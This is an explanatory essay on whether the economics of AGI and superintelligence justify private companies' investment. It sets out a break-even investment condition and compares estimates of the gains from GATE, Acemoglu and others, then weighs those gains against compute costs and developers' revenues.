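# Whether private companies will find AGI and superintelligence worth pursuing

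## What the question asks and how a company would weigh it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Several private companies are openly trying to build one or both. They are committing hundreds of billions of dollars without knowing whether they will succeed or whether they would be the ones to profit if they did. Whether companies will keep finding this worthwhile depends on economics at least as much as on computer science. It also depends on each company's own estimates of the odds of success, the payoff and the cost, any of which can be badly wrong.

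### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Its main expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models require. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on huge amounts of text and practice tasks. Inference is running the finished model to serve users. A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, whereas inference costs grow with use and usually bring in some income. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna (2026), argued in *IBM CEO* that running AI now costs more than training it.

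There is no settled test for AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared several definitions, the earliest from 1997, and most require human-level ability across the great majority of cognitive tasks. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a five-level scale of AGI that runs from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, to superhuman, so superintelligence is its top level.

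People with money at stake have wanted a definition of AGI that is easier to measure. According to The Decoder, an earlier agreement between OpenAI and its backer Microsoft reportedly added a financial test, which required the systems to be capable of generating around $100 billion or more in returns for early investors. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost* that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, applied the term to a product already on sale, arguing in a lawsuit that GPT-4 was AGI.

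"Superintelligence" has also become a looser term. In October 2026 US President Donald Trump told the government to use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) presents the change as a favour to the industry's branding.

This looseness matters to an investor because a weaker definition of AGI makes success more likely but the payoff smaller. Anyone who takes the odds from a weak definition and the payoff from a strong one will overvalue the project, and the mistake is easy to make because both definitions use the same term.

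### Who is trying, and who has held back

In its charter, OpenAI committed itself to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to its mission statement in nine years of tax filings. When OpenAI announced a restructuring, it explained that one rewording had come with a plan to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The company still aims to build AGI, though its emphasis has moved and there is some disagreement about how central the aim remains. Euronews (2026) read the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 as a retreat from AGI towards a broader rollout of its technology. In *Our principles*, however, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and wrote of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,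 reaffirmed the commitment in another note, which TechRadar covered.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states its purpose more vaguely, as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The wording comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human help. If his interpretation is right, Anthropic is heading well past AGI, even though it doesn't state that as its purpose.

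Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talks about superintelligence rather than AGI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicted that people will be using "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within the next few years, and described Meta as building a personal version for everybody. Mion (2026) reported on the essay in August 2026 in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Some of what Zuckerberg promises is superhuman, such as an unlimited supply of inventions, but much of it would not need even AGI, such as an agent that watches over its owner's sleep and plans a weekend's baking.

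DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general intelligence, and the lab has kept that goal under Google. Elon Musk's xAI, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists as owned by SpaceX, is also pursuing AGI. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's foremost goal, and later that year he described superintelligence as the stage beyond it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's goal.

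Audrey Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, called AGI "a marketing tool and investment pitch" for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mocle, who works for a nonprofit that presses companies on accountability, expected generative AI to struggle to make a profit because it was essentially a commodity whose costs rise with the number of users. Mocle also wrote that few US industries were adopting AI and that the gains from adding computing power had levelled off. Those two claims have not held up well. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But Mocle's point about motive still holds. A company that needs to raise enormous sums has every reason to describe an enormous prize, so its spending is better evidence of its intentions than its announcements are.

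By that measure, Apple is the clearest case of a large technology company that has held back. Its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was $12.72 billion in the financial year to September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). 智通财经's *AI资本开支狂潮下的“异类”* (2026) reported that this spending had stayed roughly flat since early 2023 and came to less than 5% of sales, while Apple's peers had raised theirs steeply.

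IBM is the other example, though its position is less comfortable. Caixin's *放弃大模型 克里希纳能否带领IBM完成大象转身？* (2026) reports that IBM gave up on large models and is betting on specialised ones and on software subscriptions, while AI eats into its traditional consulting business. A company that doesn't build these systems can still use them, and Krishna advises against rationing the use of AI, which he calls "a slow way to lose".

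### Starting, continuing and going further

Whether companies will pursue AGI and superintelligence can mean at least three things: whether private companies will start, whether they will keep funding the work until AGI exists, and whether they will then go on to pursue superintelligence. A confident answer to one is often little help in answering the others.

Companies have already started pursuing AGI and superintelligence, but that is limited evidence about whether they will continue, because starting was cheap by comparison. A company could invest a modest sum, look at the results and decide whether to invest more.

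Each year a company has to decide whether to continue, and each year the bills are larger. It should ignore the money already spent and compare the remaining cost with the gain still to come. This tends to favour continuing, because a project that looked doubtful as a whole can look attractive once half the cost is behind it. But that holds only if the company is getting closer to finishing. If it learns each year that the job is bigger than anyone thought, the remaining cost never shrinks. Contracts complicate the comparison further. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company should count whatever part it can't get out of as already spent.

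A company that already has AGI to sell should count only what superintelligence would add when deciding whether to pursue it. That gain might be small if AGI can already do most of the work that customers will pay for, but the extra cost might also be small if AGI systems do most of the research. If recursive self-improvement works quickly, the company may continue toward superintelligence by default unless it decides to stop.

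### The investment condition

A company weighing any of these steps can begin with a simple test. It invests if

p × s × V + R ≥ I

Here p is the chance that the effort succeeds, and V is the present value of the technology's total gain to everyone. Present value is what future money is worth today after discounting for delay and risk. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now. The discount rate should not include the chance of failure, because p already accounts for it. Finally, s is the fraction of V that the developer keeps as profit, since customers, rivals and governments will take much of the gain.

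R is the sales income the company earns while pursuing AGI, from models that fall short of it, minus the cost of the inference behind those sales. R is separate from p because the company earns it whether or not AGI ever arrives. I is the cost of the whole attempt. Both R and I should be in present-value terms.

Rearranging gives the break-even chance of success, the lowest p at which the investment pays for itself on average:

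p = (I − R) ÷ (s × V)

Suppose the attempt costs $1 trillion and AGI would be worth $50 trillion in total. A developer that keeps 5% of the gain would receive $2.5 trillion if it succeeded. With no income before then, it needs a 40% chance of success to break even on average, since 40% of $2.5 trillion equals its $1 trillion cost. If it could keep 20%, it would receive $10 trillion and need only a 10% chance.

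If the company earns $600 billion from ordinary sales along the way, its gains from AGI need to cover only the remaining $400 billion of the cost. The break-even chance then falls to 16% for the developer that keeps a twentieth of the gain and 4% for the one that keeps a fifth.

These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts, though a cost of $1 trillion is no longer far-fetched compared with commitments on Anthropic's scale. The share kept matters as much as the odds, so a vast V is a weaker argument for investing than it sounds. If s halves, the chance of success has to double. A developer that earns nothing along the way and expects to keep only 2% of the value needs to be certain of success, and below 2% no odds are good enough, despite AGI's value to the world.

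As R, the income earned on the way, approaches I, the break-even chance falls towards zero. A company in that position would build its next model for ordinary sales and could treat any profit from AGI as a bonus. So someone who thinks AGI unlikely has no particular reason to expect the spending to stop, as long as the models sell well. If sales disappoint, the case for investing depends on p and s, which are much harder to check.

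Breaking even on average is also little reassurance to a company that can make the investment only once. If the developer in the example has a 40% chance of success and earns no revenue along the way, it has a 60% chance of losing its entire trillion.

### What the condition leaves out

Passing the test means only that the project is better than doing nothing. The company could instead spend the money on specialised models, as IBM does, or return it to shareholders. An expected profit of $100 billion on a $1 trillion outlay is a poor result if the trillion would have earned $300 billion elsewhere.

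The condition also assumes that a company must invest now or never. A company that can wait a year may learn whether its chance of success is closer to 5% or 50% before it invests. Waiting can therefore be worth more than investing now, even if the investment already meets the condition. The chance to learn more can also justify a small stake in a project that doesn't meet the condition, if that stake lets the company invest more later.

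Rivals complicate nearly every term. If three developers reach AGI together, each will probably keep less of the gain than one would alone. But a company that stays out may lose its existing business if a competitor succeeds. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this should count the loss it would avoid on the left-hand side, along with the gain.

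The developer also faces a danger it shares with everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that considers only its own profit will count only the share of such a loss that it would bear itself, which may be very small.

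The people who run these companies don't all claim to be maximising profit. Altman told students at Stanford in 2024 that it didn't matter whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay its bills: "we're making AGI". Two years later Altman conceded that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributed it to a belief in universal prosperity. Altman is also raising money, so this explanation shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. But some companies have formally committed to goals other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI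 first. A company that took such commitments seriously might pay for AGI at odds that fail the test, and might also give up on it at odds that pass.

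## How large the returns from AGI could be

In the investment condition, V is what AGI would be worth to everyone, in today's money. It could come from doing work that people now do for wages, speeding up research, and creating products that nobody can make yet. Only the wages appear in existing statistics, so they are the natural starting point.

### The world's wage bill

The International Labour Organization (ILO) put workers' share of world income at 52.3% in a 2024 report covered by Business Recorder. The IMF projected world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. These figures imply labour income of about $65 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) used about $50 trillion in *AI and explosive growth redux*, so $60 trillion is a reasonable round number between the two.

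Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure of labour income includes wages and salaries, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's earnings that pays for their own labour. The total therefore includes what smallholders earn by working their land, which AI companies will not collect any time soon.

If AGI systems did a tenth of the world's $60 trillion of paid work at half the wage, they would bring in $3 trillion a year, about 45 times Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter 2026 rate. Both fractions are guesses, and the price matters as much as the amount of work. At a tenth of the wage, the same work would bring in only $600 billion, and AGI would have to do half of the world's paid work to bring in $3 trillion. At half the wage, 5% of the work would bring in $1.5 trillion and 30% would bring in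 $9 trillion. For comparison, Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites a McKinsey estimate that AI will add between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, or roughly 30% to 40% of the wage bill.

V differs from the developers' sales. In the $3 trillion example, customers also save $3 trillion, so the total gain is $6 trillion a year minus the cost of running the systems. This assumes that the people whose work AGI takes over find something equally valuable to do. If they don't, the developers' sales would be just as large, but much of that income would be money that workers used to earn, and the world as a whole would gain much less.

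Returns from AGI could exceed the wage bill. Customers would buy more of many services if prices fell by half, and the estimate leaves out research and new products. Those omissions matter most for superintelligence, because wages don't indicate the value of inventions that people could not have made.

But the benefit from faster research may be slow to arrive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, estimates that faster research would raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the paper's most extreme scenario, because research still has to wait for physical work. The paper calls this a likely lower bound, since its model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

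### How much investment the GATE model supports

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to explore how much the world should invest to gain returns this large. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the model as a loop.

The loop starts with investment, which buys "effective compute". This is raw computing power multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, so the same chip provides more effective compute when the software running on it improves. Spending on hardware and software research lowers the price of effective compute over time, but buying a lot at once raises it because chip factories and data centres take time to build.

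Next, compute automates tasks. The size of the largest training run, with some allowance for extra inference, determines which tasks AI can do. Between a starting threshold C₀ and the level T at which AI can do everything, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(T ÷ C₀)

where C is the effective compute behind the best system and f₀ is the share already automated at the start. Suppose that T is 10,000 times C₀ and that nothing is automated at first. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates another quarter of all tasks. The compute left over from training runs "digital workers". Their number on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person.

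Automation then raises output, though by less than one might expect from the number of digital workers. The tasks depend on one another, so work that only people can do holds back the rest (economists call this a Baumol effect). In the default version, people who lose their tasks move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do, which eases the bottleneck. Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

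Potlogea and Ho reported that, with default model settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged to Stargate, their data-centre project. Economic growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks.

The result is so large mainly because full automation would capture much of the world's labour income. If that is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, achieving it even one year sooner is also worth tens of trillions, so spending an enormous sum to get there faster can pay for itself.

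This reasoning holds only if full automation is possible, and GATE assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which investors ignore much of the wider benefit of AI research and see a 50% chance that automation will never get past 30% of tasks. Together these changes cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone is spending. Nearly all of the cut came from the uncertainty about automation.

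GATE also makes an assumption that is harder to defend, that AI without a body can replace people in every task, including physical ones. Epoch AI's post introducing the model, *GATE* (2025), gives this as a reason for some "unrealistic predictions", such as spending nearly $20 trillion a year on AI immediately. Potlogea and Ho likewise thought it extremely unlikely that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, as it does in the default run. The model also leaves out the time businesses take to adopt a technology, which would slow growth. But it leaves out progress outside AI and rapid recursive self-improvement too, and these would speed growth up. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general dynamics.

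For a company, though, GATE's most important assumption is that investment is chosen by a benevolent planner who wants to maximise the value of everyone's consumption. In the investment condition, this planner would count all of V, without multiplying it by s, the share that a developer keeps. The allowance for the wider benefits of research closes only part of the gap between the planner's incentive and a developer's. So GATE gives reason to think that the world might gain from spending trillions more on AI, but a company that spends far less isn't necessarily making a mistake.

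### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, expects far smaller gains from AI over the next ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he adds up the savings task by task. If AI affects the economy by making particular tasks cheaper, the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's work affected multiplied by the average saving.

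Acemoglu's inputs appear in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a research centre at Acemoglu's university. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP, and 23% of those are worth automating. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of the automated tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value they produce:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

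The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's result. None of their inputs is more than about three times his, but the formula multiplies the inputs together, so the differences compound.

Korinek and colleagues used a similar approach to compare three scenarios for 2030, without saying how likely each one is. The shares of work in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The last column applies each percentage to US output in 2026, about $31.8 trillion.

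| Scenario | Share of work done by AI | Extra GDP in 2030 | Extra output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | $2.6 trillion |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% | $10.2 trillion |

The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is much larger, so their total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, who include landlords and chip makers as well as AI developers.

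Acemoglu's view has changed little in 2026. In a June interview reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55% over a decade. Acemoglu expected companies to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1% or 1.5%. Acemoglu argued that most studies of AI and productivity look at easy, well-defined tasks that aren't typical of the economy, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a small saving. Larger gains, in Acemoglu's view, would come from AI that lets people do new things. Acemoglu's example of a new thing was the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

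In an essay the following month, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu drew a lesson from Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little benefit for the next two decades because of takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and poor compatibility. In September he suggested that current AI might be a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it. In October he granted that the models have "impressive capabilities", but still thought AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who collected Acemoglu's posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted.

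Acemoglu's 0.55% is an estimate of what AI will do if AGI doesn't arrive, so it doesn't tell us V, how much AGI would be worth if a company built it. He told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", and doubted that it was near. His view is a reason to lower p, the chance of success, and perhaps R, the income earned along the way.

A modest gain for the economy may still be large for AI companies. An extra 1% to 1.5% of American GDP is roughly $320 billion to $480 billion a year, several times Anthropic's current sales, although developers would have to share the gain with their customers and suppliers.

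### How long adoption could take

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new ability has little economic effect until someone turns it into a useful product and organisations rearrange their work around it. With electricity, that took decades. The same delay could occur even if AGI arrives. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

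They have since made it clearer that the argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone won over by a disappointing new OpenAI model might have misunderstood their view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still thought the speed of human and organisational change would limit how quickly it transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless testing rules and methods change too.

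Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds until some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan did not expect a single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

A delay can greatly reduce the value of an investment in AGI. Suppose AGI is worth $5 trillion a year after running costs, roughly the value of a tenth of the world's paid work. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $50 trillion today if it starts now and lasts indefinitely. The earlier example used this value, with a developer that spends $1 trillion, keeps 5% of the gain and needs a 40% chance of success to break even. If the same income starts ten years later, its value today falls to about $19 trillion, and the developer's 5% is worth slightly less than the $1 trillion cost. The developer would then lose money even if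 it were certain to succeed, unless it earned enough from other sales along the way. A developer that kept 20% could still break even, but the chance of success it needed would rise from 10% to about 26%.

In practice adoption would be gradual, so the loss would probably be smaller than in this example, where AGI brings in no revenue for ten years. But a company that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should still be much less willing to pay for AGI, even if it expected to build it soon.

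### What tests of paid work show

Surveyed experts seem to disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the differences between the experts' forecasts. Tests of AI can show whether it is becoming able to do work that people pay for, but they can't settle that disagreement.

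*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of whether AI can do paid remote work. It consists of 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done them for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators compared its work with the original. The agent passed if its work was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

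In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. The best agents do about as well on a separate test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where the top agent passes 45.9% of 122 tasks.

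This is hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic claims about what AI can do. Acemoglu's formula implies that less than 5% of the economy's work is both possible for AI to do and worth automating, which looks too low for the kind of work in the index. But the index covers only part of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with a client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Not every exclusion makes AI look more capable, since they also left out back-end software development, which their evaluators couldn't easily judge.

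Every project in the index also comes with a complete brief, whereas in many jobs much of the work is finding out what needs doing. Each project counts equally, so an agent could pass 41% of the projects but earn much less than 41% of the money if it did best on the low-paid ones. A client would still have to check the work to find the 59% that isn't good enough, and Acemoglu expects this kind of cost to reduce the savings.

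The index doesn't measure adoption, so the 41.3% is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A better test of their argument against GATE will come if AI becomes able to do about 30% of all tasks, including physical ones. If GATE's prediction about speed is correct, growth should already be extraordinary by then.

So far the economic data are ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that AI's benefits were beginning to show. The Decoder cautioned that the data are noisy and that the growth might have come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using it. Korinek and colleagues think the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has only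 just begun. Almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

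## What development costs and how far sales cover it

The cost of pursuing AGI, which is I in the investment condition, is mostly the cost of computing. Developers rarely publish their costs in detail, but Epoch AI has pieced together breakdowns for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from documents they published before selling shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are rougher because they come from late-2025 projections reported in the press.

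| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

Research compute is the largest item for all three. It covers much more than the final training run, because researchers run many experiments first. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

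Data centres have no row in the table because developers mostly rent them, and the rent is part of the price of compute. A typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs its builder $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the buildings and machines, and allowing for the cost of capital, gives about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that.

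### What a developer could get back

A company can't recover what it has spent on research compute. It keeps only a model and some knowledge, and both lose commercial value as rivals improve. It can't recover the salaries it has paid either, though it can stop paying them.

Chips are different because others can use them. Their resale value depends on how long they stay useful, which is usually limited less by breakdowns than by newer chips that do the same work more cheaply. Estimates of annual cost are very sensitive to that lifespan. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, but about $13 billion if it lasts three.

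A shortage is currently supporting the value of existing chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and Anthropic was still paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. But a developer is most likely to want to sell or rent out chips when its own sales disappoint. Its rivals may well be trying to do the same then, which makes the resale value least dependable at that time.

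One large loan gives some idea of how lenders see the risk. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the racks. The chip maker Broadcom has also promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. It has no such guarantee and is repaid last, so those lenders depend on Anthropic's payments and the price of used racks. Their higher rate would be a fairly modest premium if they expected the chips to become worthless quickly, though it may reflect confidence in Anthropic more than in the chips.

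Buildings and power connections should hold their value longer, but they account for less of the cost. Epoch AI earlier estimated that computing hardware makes up $30 billion of a typical $44 billion per gigawatt.

A developer that rents may not escape these risks, because a long contract can be as hard to get out of as a purchase. Some contracts are easier to leave. In a note for investors, inter.capital describes an Anthropic agreement with SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. The full agreement is worth up to $45 billion, but the amount Anthropic can't avoid is closer to three months' rent. Without such a clause, the developer owes the money even if customers don't turn up, so inference becomes a fixed cost.

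### What the largest technology companies are spending

The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing services, do most of the building. Axios reported that their AI capital expenditure was expected to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI puts total AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year.

These sums overlap with the developers' own costs. When Anthropic rents a Google data centre, its payments help Google recover what it spent on construction, so adding the two together would count the same chips twice. The sums also include spending that isn't aimed at AGI. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

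In Epoch AI's one-gigawatt example, $38 billion of construction leads to costs of $8.5 billion a year, or about 22% of the construction cost. If that ratio holds for the whole $700 billion, the equipment bought in 2026 will cost its owners roughly $157 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. Even if the two companies paid all of that to the equipment's owners, the owners would need other customers, or profits from their own products, to cover the annual cost of what they bought in 2026.

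Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

### How each model can pay while the company loses money

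In a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer's annual accounts can make a sound business look like a failing one. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes the start of his example, in which a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. That is twice what the model cost, but in 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training the next one, so it loses $800 million that year. In 2025 the second model brings in $2 billion while the third costs $10 billion, and the loss grows to $8 billion.

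The arithmetic is simple if each model sells for one year and its revenue is net of inference costs. Let C be last year's training cost, m the revenue a model earns for each dollar of training, and g the number of times this year's training costs more than last year's. The company's result for the year is

(m − g) × C

In Amodei's example m is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses eight times the previous year's training cost. It first turns a profit in the year its training cost is less than twice the previous year's. The table continues the example to 2026 and then holds the training cost steady in 2027. The last column shows the results if a rival makes every model obsolete after six months of sales, so that each earns half as much.

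| Year | Training cost | Revenue from last year's model | Result | Result with a six-month selling life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | none | −$0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion | −$9 billion |
| 2026 | $100 billion | $20 billion | −$80 billion | −$90 billion |
| 2027 | $100 billion | $200 billion | +$100 billion | $0 |

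With a full year of sales, the 2027 profit covers all the earlier losses, which total $88.9 billion. With six months of sales, the company only breaks even in 2027 and never recovers the $100 billion it has lost by then. With four months, it keeps losing money even if training costs stay flat.

The profit in 2027 also depends on customers spending ten times as much as they did the year before. Suppose demand stops growing and the $100 billion model brings in the same $20 billion as its predecessor. The company then loses another $80 billion if it trains a replacement at the same cost. If it stops training, it keeps the $20 billion but has still lost nearly $69 billion overall. The company becomes profitable if growth in training costs slows, but it can be ruined if growth in sales slows, and it can't choose which happens once it has paid for the larger model.

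A developer has to reserve data centres one to two years before it needs them, so it can go bankrupt if its revenue falls short of its forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example of Anthropic buying $1 trillion a year of compute on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, 20% below the forecast, he said "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026).

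*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* also warns that a developer that stops building larger models may be undercut by free alternatives as they catch up, and never reach the profitable year at the bottom of the table. Amodei's example shows that a good business can have annual losses, but it can't show that any actual model earns twice its cost.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tried to estimate how far sales covered the cost of developing GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. Because OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, they counted everything the company sold during those four months, including access to older models, and estimated the costs from press reports and other public information. The figures below include corrections they made in March 2026.

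OpenAI took in about $6 billion over the period and spent $4 billion on inference. That left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Staff who worked on running the models rather than on research cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. After these costs, OpenAI had roughly broken even. It probably made a loss after giving Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an existing agreement.

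None of this includes the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months between the releases of o3, an earlier model, and GPT-5. The gross profit covered only 40% of that. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

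The weakest part of the estimate is the choice of which research to count, which Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge is partly arbitrary. Including the work on earlier reasoning models that led to GPT-5 would make the loss larger. Assigning some of the $5 billion to later models that benefited from the research would make it smaller. OpenAI spent nearly half of its 2025 inference budget on people who used ChatGPT for free. It could have raised its margin by serving fewer of them, but many of its paying customers start as free users.

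Even with generous adjustments, it is hard to get from 40% of the development cost to the 200% in Amodei's example. Amodei compared revenue with the cost of training, while Sevilla and colleagues compared gross profit with all research spending. The second comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to continue, because failed experiments cost money too. But Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since it brought in customers and helped OpenAI raise money. They also think it very possible that AI companies will become profitable.

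### Anthropic's accounts

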